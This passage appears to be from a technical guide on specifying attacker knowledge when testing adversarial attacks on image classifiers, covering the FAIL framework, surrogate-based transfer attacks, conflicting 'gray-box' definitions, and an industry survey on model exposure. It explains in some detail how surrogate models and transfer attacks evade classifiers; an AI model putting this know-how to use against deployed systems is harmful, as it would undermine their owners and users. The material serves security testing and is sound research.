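Step 3 is easy to forget. An attacker who lacks the training data, some features or the algorithm can't reproduce the weights either. A tester who compares her only with the fully informed attacker will therefore overestimate how much the missing piece weakens her attack.

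Testing at a single limit on changes can miss the value of a piece of knowledge. In the two-feature example, the attacks with the true weights and with the surrogate's weights both fail at a limit of 0.9 and both succeed at 1.1, so a tester who used either limit would see no benefit from knowing the true weights. The tester should therefore try several limits.

The value of a piece of knowledge is

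S(K) − S(K without that piece),

where K is everything the attacker knows and S(K) is the highest success rate on the target among all the attacks she could run with that knowledge. S uses the highest rate because a better-informed attacker can always fall back on a weaker attacker's method. If the attacker can't query the target, the tester should choose her surrogate by its results on other models.

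Several surrogates are necessary because a single one may be unusually good or bad. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) checks for this by using two surrogates that differ only in their random starting weights to attack 100 target models, then counting how often the two give the same outcome for an image.

The best choice of surrogate architecture is just as uncertain. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google with 180 combinations of surrogate model, training data and attack method. No surrogate architecture was best overall, and a network of medium depth could do better than shallower and deeper ones.

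### The four dimensions of FAIL

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, ran a test of this kind. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions and asks questions about each:

| Dimension | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The features she can read | Which features could the defender keep secret? Can she get their exact values? |
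| Algorithm | The learning algorithm she uses for her surrogate | Does she know the kind of algorithm? Are the training algorithm and the parameters secret? |
| Instances | The labeled training examples she has | Does she know all of the training set, or part of it? Does she have enough examples to train a robust classifier? |
| Leverage | The features she can change | Which ones can she change, and with what side effects? |

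The first three dimensions of FAIL describe what the attacker knows, and the fourth, leverage, describes what the attacker can do. In Biggio and Roli's notation, features correspond to X, instances to D, and algorithm to both f and w. FAIL has no dimension for queries, although Suciu and colleagues mention a query limit as a separate constraint on the attacker.

### Eleven tests of one attack

The attack they tested is JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels a lot instead of changing every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe how it works in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The attacker picks a wrong class t and gives each pixel i the score

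(∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|,

where Fⱼ is the network's output for class j. The score is high if brightening the pixel raises the output for t and lowers the outputs for the other classes. If brightening it would lower the output for t or raise the total for the others, the score is zero. She changes the pixels with the highest scores first. In its original form, the attack stops as soon as the network answers t.

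The target was a small convolutional network that recognized MNIST's handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. Suciu and colleagues ran 100 attacks in each of 11 settings:

| Setting | Success on the surrogate (perceived) | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 80% | 80% |
| Features: outer pixels hidden, "32%" | 67% | 3% |
| Features: outer pixels hidden, "62%" | 86% | 7% |
| Algorithm: one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
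| Algorithm: half as many neurons in the fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Instances: 70% of the training set | 93% | 18% |
| Instances: 80% of the training set and some new samples, 45,000 in all | 90% | 18% |
| Instances: the same, 50,000 in all | 96% | 19% |
| Leverage: can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage: can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Leverage: can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

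The last column, which the paper calls "potential" success, is the share of the 100 altered images that would fool the target if the attacker submitted them all, including those that failed on her surrogate. If she submitted only the images that worked on her surrogate, she would fool the target at most that many times. In the "32%" setting, she would submit 67 images, and at most 3 would fool the target.

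Suciu and colleagues report that cropping a frame 3 or 6 pixels wide from each image removed 32% and 62% of the features, but these percentages seem to be the shares that the attacker could still see. MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels, so removing a 3-pixel frame leaves 22 by 22, or 62% of the pixels, and removing a 6-pixel frame leaves 16 by 16, or 33%. If so, the attacker who saw more of the image did slightly better, as one would expect.

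Small differences in the table mean little. With 100 attacks, a measured rate of 19% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the tests can't distinguish 18% from 20%. That margin covers only chance in the choice of images, and training another surrogate could shift the results further.

### Success on the surrogate can mislead

The attacker with the shallower network would have been the most confident, because 99 of her 100 attacks worked on her surrogate. Only 10 of them worked on the target. The fully informed attacker had a lower perceived success rate, 80%, but eight times as many real successes. A shallow network may be easier to fool, in which case a high perceived rate shows only that the surrogate is weak. The PDFrate attacker who trained on substitute data also overestimated how well her files would work.

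Even with stronger attacks, success on the surrogate is no better a guide to success on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. They built most of the attacks on the same ResNet-50 surrogate. The table shows four of the attacks. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like the surrogate, while ViT is a transformer, a quite different architecture.

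| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (repeated gradient steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum from earlier steps) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF (looks for changes that still work when the image shifts slightly) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS (uses randomly transformed and perturbed images) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

All four attacks look almost perfect on the surrogate, but their success against the ViT ranges from 7.5% to 90.6%.

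The value of knowledge also depends on the attack. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues built on the ViT itself fooled it more than 99% of the time. Having the ViT therefore raises the success rate by over 90 percentage points for an attacker who would otherwise use I-FGSM on ResNet-50, but by only about 9 points for one who would otherwise use OPS. A tester who tried only I-FGSM, the older attack, would greatly overestimate how much secrecy protects the model.

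The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. The figures above count any wrong answer as a success. When the attacker needed one particular wrong answer, OPS fooled the ViT only 13.0% of the time. Another attack, SU, succeeded on every image against the surrogate but on 6.2% of images against VGG-16.

### How much hiding the features cost the attacker

Of the limits on the attacker's knowledge in the FAIL test, hiding the features reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 3% and 7%. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret was the most important factor in the reduction.

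The drop from 80% exaggerates the effect of hiding the features, though, because the attacker also lost the weights. The FAIL test has no setting in which she lacks only the weights. The closest are the settings with incomplete training data, where she had the right features and architecture and succeeded 18% to 19% of the time. Hiding the features lowered her success rate by another 11 to 16 percentage points. That is still a larger drop than the wrong architecture caused, which was between zero and about 9 points.

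Hiding the outer pixels also kept her from changing them, but the leverage tests suggest that most of her loss came from her poor surrogate. If the "62%" is the share of pixels she could see, she could change the same central 22 by 22 pixels as the attacker in the last row of the table, who succeeded 80% of the time.

The other two leverage results probably overstate how much limited leverage hurts the attacker. Suciu and colleagues discarded any changes that fell in a border around the image, and the perceived rate stayed at exactly 80% however wide the border was. This suggests that the attacker planned her changes for the whole image and then lost those in the border. An attacker who knew about the border would put all her changes inside it and might do much better than 4%. To measure leverage alone, the tester has to let the attacker take her limits into account when she plans her changes.

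### Why the architecture result differed from earlier work

Papernot and colleagues reported that the surrogate's architecture had a "limited impact" on the attack's success. In the FAIL test, attacks that used a shallower or narrower surrogate network had a success rate of only 10% or 20%. Suciu and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier finding.

They attribute it to how the earlier attacker got her training data. She started with 150 images and had the target label them. After training a surrogate, she moved each image a small step in the direction that most affected the surrogate's output for its label, and had the target label the new images too. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 9,600 images after six rounds. Because the surrogate was trained on the target's own labels, many of them for images chosen to reveal the target's decision boundary, it could imitate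 the target closely even with a different architecture. The attacker in the FAIL test sent no queries to the target.

This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. To compare architectures, Papernot and colleagues used a one-step attack that changed every pixel by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a very large change. When they tried JSMA, success depended heavily on how many pixels they changed. Changing 7% of the pixels fooled the target 14.7% of the time on average, which is close to the FAIL results, and changing 29% fooled it 55.5% of the time. Papernot and colleagues also made JSMA continue after the surrogate had given the wrong answer. Suciu and colleagues probably let it stop there, which leaves an image that only just fools the surrogate, because the changes in the FAIL test were small and varied in size.

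The contradiction is also smaller than it sounds, because a tester today might not describe the differences between architectures as limited. Across the nine that Papernot and colleagues compared, success ranged from 43% to 76%, and the target's own architecture did best.

The FAIL results come from one old attack on one small network, using a dataset of simple digits. The fully informed attack failed a fifth of the time even though the network had no defense, so the baseline was weak. Later tests with stronger attacks, such as those by Wang and colleagues, vary the surrogate's architecture or training but don't hide features, so they can't confirm that hidden features matter most.

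### When more knowledge lowers the measured success

In a separate test, Suciu and colleagues poisoned an image classifier's training data. An attacker with 70% of the original training set had a potential success rate of 76%, compared with 74% for a fully informed attacker, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers say success may not always rise with knowledge. The attack on the Bayesian wine model showed a similar reversal, and there are clearer examples.

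Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist pixel changes of 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.4. Attacks that used the classifier's own gradient succeeded 43% of the time, while attacks that used a surrogate model's gradient succeeded 71% of the time. The training had masked the gradient near each image without making the classifier much harder to fool. When they trained it to resist changes of 0.3 instead, the direct attack did better than the surrogate attack, as it usually does, succeeding 30% of the time compared with 10%.

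Copying the target's training exactly can also produce a poor surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and saved them at many points during training. They used these versions to craft MI-FGSM attacks on a separately trained ResNet18, changing each pixel by up to 0.05. The target's accuracy was 15.6% with a fully trained surrogate and 2.2% with one saved partway through training. The partly trained version also worked better against four other architectures. Miller and Vosoughi suggest that it has a smoother loss, an advantage Demontis and colleagues also found in simple surrogates. On ImageNet the benefit of partial training was smaller, and with one surrogate architecture, MobileNetV2, it mostly disappeared or reversed.

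Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, can have a similar effect. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), surrogates trained this way produced stronger transfer attacks than ordinary surrogates. An attacker who knows that the target had ordinary training might still do better with an adversarially trained surrogate.

Reversals like these suggest that the baseline is weak, as in the wine experiment. For example, an attacker who knows the target's training recipe can still stop her own training early.

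The deepfake experiments by Serrano and colleagues include another reversal. On images from the second dataset, PGD succeeded 65.1% of the time when the surrogate was the target itself and 66.7% when it had a different architecture. Their other two attacks also succeeded less often with the target itself, by 6 points for one of them. On images from the original dataset, PGD with the target itself succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the 65.1% probably understates what the attack can achieve. Serrano and colleagues ran PGD for only four steps, and a tester could start by running it for longer.

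### Removing several pieces together

The FAIL test removed one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time, but most real attackers lack several, and adding up the separate effects doesn't predict the combined effect. In one of the car-network tests by Longari and colleagues, an attacker who lacked both the architecture and the training data did no worse than an attacker who lacked just one of them. Lacking either one already meant not having the exact weights, so lacking the other as well made little further difference.

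Testing one piece of knowledge at a time can also make important pieces look unimportant. If an attacker can approximate a hidden feature from her data, or make up for poor data with a good feature list, losing either may barely weaken the attack, even though losing both may ruin it.

The safest design tests every combination of conditions. Alecci and colleagues did this for three conditions: whether the attacker and the defender share a data source, an architecture and a class balance. Three conditions with two options each give eight cases, and FAIL's four dimensions would give sixteen. Their experiment was much larger because each condition had several versions. They trained 24 models for each of three tasks and used every model to attack every model, including itself. With seven attacks, this came to 12,096 tests. A tester who can't run that many could test the full-knowledge case, the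 cases that each remove one piece of knowledge, and the combinations most likely to occur in practice.

Alecci and colleagues also included six edits that need no model, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square. They compared each edit with each gradient attack in every case, making 336 comparisons per task. The edits did better in 79 to 101 of these, mostly when the surrogate had the wrong architecture. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the edits changed the image far more visibly than a gradient attack would. But a tester should include such an attack, under the same limit on changes, to show how often attacks succeed without any knowledge of the target.

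## Comparing attackers described in different papers

Few testers can run thousands of tests, so most have to compare results from different papers to judge how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. Two papers may use the same label, such as "gray-box", for very different attackers, so testers have to translate each label into what the attacker knows about the training data, features, algorithm, parameters and defense.

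### What "gray-box" has meant

Two defenses published in 2017 show how much the meaning of "gray-box" can vary. The defense in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) transforms every image before classifying it. One transformation, total variance minimization, keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits them. Another, image quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of unaltered photographs. The paper's gray-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights but doesn't know about the transformation.

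*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) protects a classifier with auto-encoders trained to reproduce ordinary images. It rejects images that an auto-encoder reproduces badly and passes reconstructions of the rest to the classifier. The paper's gray-box attacker knows the classifier completely. She also knows the defense's structure, hyperparameters and training set, but not its parameters.

Both gray-box attackers have the classifier's weights, but Guo and colleagues' attacker doesn't know about the defense, while MagNet's could build her own copy of it. Guo and colleagues report that their best defenses stop 60% of gray-box attacks. A reader who had learned the term from MagNet would think these defenses could withstand someone who knew how they worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested such an attacker. She could make the classifier return any class she chose, and its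 accuracy under the strongest of the defenses fell to 0%.

Three papers test MagNet against attackers with different knowledge. Meng and Chen report that choosing an auto-encoder at random raised accuracy from 0% against a white-box attacker to 80% against their gray-box one. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet in the gray-box setting by training their own copy of the defense and transferring attacks from it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) evaded MagNet with an attacker who didn't know that any defense existed. This result is stronger evidence against MagNet because its attacker knows less.

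Surveys define "gray-box" differently. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call an attacker gray-box if she has partial knowledge of the target or can query it. This includes an attacker who can query the target but sees only labels. They class transfer attacks as black-box because a surrogate reveals nothing directly about the target. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's own training set therefore fits both categories, since knowing that set is partial knowledge of the target. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, instead class query attacks as black-box. Their examples of gray-box attackers are one who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who has similar training data but not the weights.

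| Source | What the gray-box attacker has | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | The features, the kind of algorithm and similar data | The training data and the weights |
| Guo and colleagues | The classifier's architecture and weights | Any knowledge of the defense |
| Meng and Chen | The classifier, and the defense's design and training | The defense's parameters |
| Räber and colleagues | The classifier, and the defense's output for any image | The defense's gradient |
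| Arce and colleagues | The kind of model and fresh data | The training data and the prior assumptions |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Any part of the target, or query access | Whatever remains |
| Guo, Qian and colleagues | The architecture, or similar data | The weights |

Some papers define gray-box as anything between white-box and black-box, so its meaning depends on how they define those two terms. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) defines it this way. Its black-box attacker can send queries, which would make her gray-box in the 2024 survey. The label can also describe a defender. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a study of defenses against hidden triggers planted during training, gives the example of a gray-box defender who has the model's weights but not its training data.

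Recent papers still use "gray-box" as Guo and colleagues did. *VideoPure* (2025) uses it for attacks on video classifiers and points out that this gray-box attack is a white-box attack when there is no defense. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses it for attacks on images that AI agents see on web pages. An attacker who knew about the defense removed most of the protection that JPEG compression had seemed to give.

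Since definitions can also be loose, a reader should check them against the experiment. Guo and colleagues, for example, once call their own gray-box setting "white-box." Four questions usually identify the attacker:

- Which network supplied the attack's gradient?
- What data did that network learn from?
- Did the attack use any answers from the target?
- Was the defense running when those answers came back?

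Asking these questions can also reveal an unequal comparison within a paper. Guo and colleagues compared their defenses with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks built against several models. Under DeepFool, a standard gradient attack, accuracy was 51.51% with their combined transformations and 1.84% with ensemble adversarial training. But the attacker had the adversarially trained network's weights, which contained its entire defense, and didn't know about the transformations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this difference favored their method.

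### Two attackers called "zero-knowledge"

"Zero-knowledge" has two established meanings, both from 2017:

| What the attacker knows | Biggio and Roli | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's weights | At best an estimate | Exact |
| The classifier's answers | Can get them through queries | Can compute them herself |
| The defense | Not part of the definition | Doesn't know that it exists |

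Confusing the two attackers can lead readers to overrate or underrate a defense. A classifier that withstands Biggio and Roli's attacker may fail immediately against Carlini and Wagner's, who has its weights. A detector that Carlini and Wagner's attacker evades may still be useful against Biggio and Roli's, who might not even fool the classifier.

Other papers use different names for Carlini and Wagner's attacker. Guo and colleagues use "gray-box," Räber and colleagues use "black-box," and the 2018 paper on MagNet uses "oblivious."

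### Ranking attackers by what they can compute

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, replace these labels with a list of items in four categories:

| Category | Items an attacker may have |
|---|---|
| Model | Weights, exact architecture, a list of possible architectures, scores, labels |
| Data | The training set, other samples from the same distribution, data from elsewhere |
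| Training | The whole training procedure, or single facts about it, such as the loss function |
| Defense | The method and its parameters, the method alone, a list of possible defenses |

The scheme represents each item as an *oracle*, an imaginary service that returns a fixed kind of information when the attacker submits an input. The label oracle returns the target's label for that input, while the weight oracle returns the weights whatever the input. An oracle can also count the attacker's remaining queries, so the scheme can express a query limit.

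One oracle *dominates* another if an efficient program could work out the second oracle's answers from the first one's. In symbols, A dominates B if there is an efficient program p such that

p(A(x)) = B(x) for every input x.

A list of possibilities dominates any longer list that contains it. For example, knowing that the target is a ResNet-50 dominates knowing that it is one of five architectures that include ResNet-50.

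The weights dominate the scores because an attacker who has the weights can run the model and compute the scores herself. (Fenaux and Kerschbaum assume that the architecture comes with the weights.) The scores don't dominate the weights in general, because infinitely many sets of weights for a nonlinear model may agree with any finite number of scores. Linear models are an exception, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out and as the three queries in the two-feature example showed.

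An attacker who sees a model's scores has more information than one who sees only its labels. The label is the class with the highest score, so the first attacker can work it out from the scores, but two models can give an input the same label with different scores, as 3a + b − 4 and 6a + 2b − 8 do.

An attacker who knows only the target's architecture, such as ResNet-50, can't be ranked against one who has only its training data, because neither reveals the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum give no order across categories. To rank two fully described attackers, a tester can compare them category by category. If one knows more in some categories and no less in the others, that attacker ranks higher. If each knows more in a different category, this rule doesn't rank them.

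The rule doesn't rank the exact training set above fresh samples from the same distribution, because neither can be computed from the other. It also doesn't count good approximations, so a surrogate that agrees with the target on 99% of inputs does not dominate the target's labels, even though it may be nearly as useful to an attacker.

A specification needs two things that Fenaux and Kerschbaum's categories leave out. They have no category for features, because they deal only with images, where the attacker can read every pixel. A tester would have to add one for a malware detector. Their data category also doesn't record how much data the attacker has. Suya and colleagues grade the amount, and record how detailed the target's answers are and whether the attacker can send queries interactively, but their scheme covers only black-box attacks.

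### Five attackers who use the same method

Fenaux and Kerschbaum illustrate their categories with PGD. Madry and colleagues, who made this gradient attack a standard test, had used it to simulate five attackers against networks with adversarial training:

| Attacker | Model | Data | Training | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. White-box, ordinary loss | Weights | None | Loss function | Full |
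| 2. White-box, Carlini and Wagner's loss | Weights | None | None | Full |
| 3. Black-box, separately trained copy | Scores and architecture | Training set | Whole procedure | Full |
| 4. Black-box, copy trained only on natural images | Scores and architecture | Training set | Whole procedure | None |
| 5. Black-box, different architecture | Possible architectures | Training set | Whole procedure | Full |

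The defense entry for attacker 1 follows Fenaux and Kerschbaum's written description of her. This entry makes no practical difference, because adversarial training changes the model's weights, which she already knows.

Attacker 3 ranks above attacker 4, who lacks only knowledge of the defense, and above attacker 5, who lacks only the exact architecture and the scores. Attackers 4 and 5 can't be ranked against each other, because attacker 4 knows more about the model and attacker 5 knows more about the defense. The label "black-box" doesn't show these differences, or that all three black-box attackers have the target's training set.

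Attackers 1 and 3 can't be ranked either, because attacker 1 has the weights and attacker 3 has the training data. Most testers would still expect attacker 1 to do better, since the weights are all she needs to compute the gradient. The ranking compares how much the attackers know, not how useful each item is.

The table also mixes what an attacker knows with what her attack uses. Attackers 1 and 2 could be the same person trying two loss functions. Attacker 2 appears to know less about the training only because her attack doesn't need the target's loss. Conversely, the table lists scores for attackers 3 and 4 that they may never have used, because an attack built on a separate copy needs no scores from the target.

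### Pooled results from published attacks

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mostly from 2022 and 2023, and kept 20 for their quality and relevance. They then compared the success rates that the papers themselves reported for attacks that aim for any wrong answer. These are the averages on undefended ImageNet classifiers:

| Knowledge of the model | Other knowledge | Attack | Limit applies to | Success |
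|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | ATA | Number of pixels changed | 100% |
| Weights | Same-distribution data | SSAH | Largest change per pixel | 98.56% |
| Weights | Training data | BIA | Largest change per pixel | 97.82% |
| Weights | None | LGV | Largest change per pixel | 97.1% |
| Labels | None | MASSA | Straight-line distance | 99.49% |
| Scores | None | Pixle | Number of pixels changed | 98.5% |
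| Possible architectures | Training data and procedure | BIA | Largest change per pixel | 93.48% |
| Possible architectures | Training data and procedure | ATA | Number of pixels changed | 79.65% |
| Possible architectures | Training data and procedure | LGV | Largest change per pixel | 72.4% |
| Possible architectures | Training procedure; data unclear | SSAH | Largest change per pixel | 19.14% |

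The last four rows are transfer attacks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer "might not be as difficult as previously thought," because the best of these attacks came close to the white-box results. They set the 19% result aside, partly because it came from a single target. One of their tables lists this attacker as having data from elsewhere, but another lists her as also having the training data and fresh samples. It is therefore unclear whether her data contributed to her poor result.

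We can use the ranking rule to check the rest of the table. An attacker with the weights can compute every label, so she can run any attack that needs only labels. But the attack that used only labels succeeded slightly more often than three of the four attacks that used the weights. The difference in knowledge can't explain this, so other differences between the experiments must have affected the success rates.

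One such difference is the limit on how much each attack could change an image. BIA could change each pixel by up to 10/256 and SSAH by up to 8/256, while Fenaux and Kerschbaum found no stated limit for LGV. ATA could completely change up to 1,024 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. There is no way to convert between changing a few pixels completely and changing all of them slightly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum acknowledge that these differences make the comparison uneven.

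Results also depend on the attack method. BIA and LGV have the same entries for knowledge in the transfer rows, but their averages differ by 21 percentage points. The choice of targets explains little of this, since BIA averaged 91.9% and LGV 72.4% on the three architectures that both attacks were tested on. The gap between the two methods is much larger than the gap of about 4 points between BIA's transfer and white-box results.

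A fairer way to estimate the cost of lacking the weights is to compare each method with itself:

| Method | Success with the weights | Success by transfer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 97.82% | 93.48% | 4 points |
| ATA | 100% | 79.65% | 20 points |
| LGV | 97.1% | 72.4% | 25 points |
| SSAH | 98.56% | 19.14% | 79 points |

Only BIA's results support the idea that attacks lose little effectiveness when they have to transfer. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because no method was tested on the same architecture in both settings. ATA, for example, was tested on transformers when the attacker had the weights and on convolutional networks when the attack had to transfer.

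### Ordinary errors and defended targets

The success rates also include images that the classifier would have misclassified anyway. LGV's transfer attack had a success rate of 45.4% against Inception-v3, which gets about 24% of unaltered images wrong, so the attack added only about 22 points. To correct for this, Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose the score

s² − b²,

where s is the success rate and b is the error rate on unaltered images. For the Inception-v3 result, the score is 0.454² − 0.238², or about 0.15.

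Squaring the error rates makes the score favor attacks on poorer classifiers. An attack that raises a classifier's error rate from 0% to 20% scores 0.04, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% scores 0.20, five times as much for the same increase. This works against Fenaux and Kerschbaum's aim of not rewarding attacks on classifiers that were already poor. Reporting both rates, or the simple difference between them, would be clearer. Several of the papers reported no error rate on unaltered images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum had to use one from another paper.

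The CIFAR-10 results seem to be stronger evidence for transfer, because the no-box attack by Bose and colleagues did about as well against defended networks as two white-box attacks. The white-box attacks had average success rates of 42.13% and 41.70%. The no-box attack averaged 42.52% across the five results that Fenaux and Kerschbaum list, although they give its average as 47.52%.

However, these averages come from different networks. Four of the five targets in the transfer test had ensemble adversarial training. The fifth used the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, and the transfer attack raised its error rate by only about 9 points, from 12.9% to 21.6%. The better of the two white-box attacks raised the error rate of twelve other defended networks by an average of about 30 points. The transfer attack may therefore have nearly tied only because its targets were easier.

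The attack method again made a large difference on a single defended CIFAR-10 classifier, which misclassified 15.08% of unaltered images. SSAH and another attack, A³, both used the classifier's weights. SSAH succeeded on 21.32% of images and A³ on 46.99%. A³ also used the training loss, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also conclude that training data is critical for transfer. Their main example is a CIFAR-10 attack that used data from elsewhere and succeeded 47.19% of the time, compared with 92.62% for the attack by Bose and colleagues, which used the training set. The conclusion is plausible, but the example is weak because the first attack was tested against a single custom-built network, and they themselves call its result unreliable.

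The pooled results do support the narrower claim that a good transfer attack can come close to white-box success against undefended image classifiers if the attacker has the target's training data and knows its training procedure. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of the transfer attacks used the target's training procedure to build surrogates, and that the papers assumed this knowledge without stating it.

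None of the attackers in the 83 papers used information about a defense, so the pooled results can't show how much that information helps an attacker, even though it is one of the framework's four categories.

### A template for stating the attacker's knowledge

A template makes omissions like these easier to notice. Each entry should list what the attacker has and, if different, what the attack uses. "None" and "not needed" are better than a blank, because a blank could also mean that the researchers forgot the item.

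The example below describes the gray-box attack by Guo and colleagues on a ResNet-50 that they had retrained on quilted images.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The whole system, including any preprocessing | An ImageNet classifier that quilts each image before classifying it |
| Goal and limit | Which errors count, and how much she may change | Any wrong answer; an average change of 6% of the image's straight-line length |
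| Training data | Source, amount, labels and overlap with the target's data | Not needed, because she has the weights |
| Features | What she can compute, read and change | She can read and change every pixel, but doesn't know that quilting will alter her image |
| Algorithm | Kind of model, architecture and training procedure | Exact architecture; the attack doesn't need the rest |
| Parameters | Exact, partly known or estimated | Exact weights of the retrained network |
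| Queries | Type of answer, number, timing, and whether the defense is running | None |
| Defense | Unaware, list of candidates, method, or method and parameters | Unaware |
| Surrogate | The model that supplies the gradient | The target's own network, without the quilting |
| Result | Accuracy with and without the attack, and the strongest attack tried | 69.66% without an attack; 30.51% under the strongest of four |

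The row for the defense shows that the 30.51% doesn't apply to an attacker who knows about the quilting. It also distinguishes the attacker in that result from the gray-box attacker in *MagNet*, whose entry would be "method and training known, parameters unknown." Both attackers would have "exact weights" in the row for the classifier's parameters.

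## Choosing assumptions for a deployed system

The template lists what to state about an attacker, but the tester of a deployed product still has to fill in each row. The entries depend on what a particular attacker could find out, so the tester should look for places where that attacker could learn each item.

### Where an attacker could learn each item

| Item | Possible sources | Question for the system's owner |
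|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public datasets, websites the company collected from, a data breach | How much of our data could someone else download? |
| Features | Papers, documentation, talks, software on the attacker's own device | Which features have we described in public? |
| Algorithm | Papers, open-source code, the product's response times | Did we start from a standard architecture? |
| Parameters | Released weights, a model inside a phone app, a stolen file | Does the model ever leave our servers? |
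| Queries | The product itself, a trial account, a purchased copy | What does each answer contain, and who enforces the limit? |
| Defense | Papers, advertising, rejected inputs | Would a rejection reveal that a defense exists? |

Public sources can reveal a lot about a deployed classifier. PDFrate's designers published descriptions of two-thirds of its features, and Google released the weights of Gmail's file-type detector.

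The answers also differ from one attacker to another. A former employee may have a copy of the weights but no account, while a customer may have unlimited queries and nothing else. In *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for ranking the risks to a machine learning system, the owner therefore fills in a questionnaire for one attacker at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The owner rates from 0 to 1 how easily that attacker could, for example, manipulate the model's inputs. The method combines these ratings with success rates from published attacks. A tester can likewise write one specification per attacker.

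### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of industry AI practitioners. Between April and July 2023, 271 people answered at least part of an anonymous 43-question survey, and 201 completed it. Each described one project and reported what a third party (someone other than the company's employees and clients) could access.

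| What a third party can do | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Get the training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Get the model | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submit inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| See the outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

In the most common combination, reported by 32.8% of participants, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs but had neither the model nor the training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the results. The remaining participants gave other answers or none. Grosse and colleagues calculate that white-box evasion, which requires the model and a way to submit inputs, was possible against the systems of 4.1% of participants, and black-box evasion against those of 34.6%.

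They also asked how many queries an outsider could send, and compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need:

| Queries allowed | Participants | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries, because few systems allow as many as most attacks need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 24% of participants (the last three rows combined) allowed enough for such an attack. The conclusion is better supported for the 52% who allowed fewer than 100 queries or none.

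A query limit is also easy to change. Grosse and colleagues point out that an owner could add one to an unlimited system and advise against basing a security assessment on such settings. The same caution applies to a system that has a limit, because someone may later raise it.

Private training data may be less private than the first table suggests. Among participants who said that outsiders could not access their training data, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, and about 17% had taken more than half of it from them. An attacker could collect some of the same examples. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker who can get the original model may know part of the target's weights or have a good surrogate.

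The survey doesn't provide data for every row of the template. Grosse and colleagues asked whether the encoding of inputs was secret, but the answers weren't informative enough to use. They left out a question on whether outputs included confidence scores because it was too specific for some kinds of system. Participants could report only the channels they knew about, so the true exposure may be higher. Most worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and access may have changed since 2023.

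Participants who knew more about AI security did not report giving outsiders significantly less access, so a tester shouldn't assume that a product reveals little just because its developers know a lot about AI security.

### What real attackers have done

An attacker who could learn a lot about a system may not bother. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from gradient-based attacks. They then examined web pages (9,000 according to their slides, 4,600 according to NIST's account of the study) that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Most of the pages differed from anything in the detector's training data. According to NIST, the researchers identified 100 pages as adversarial, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping,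 masking or blurring images.

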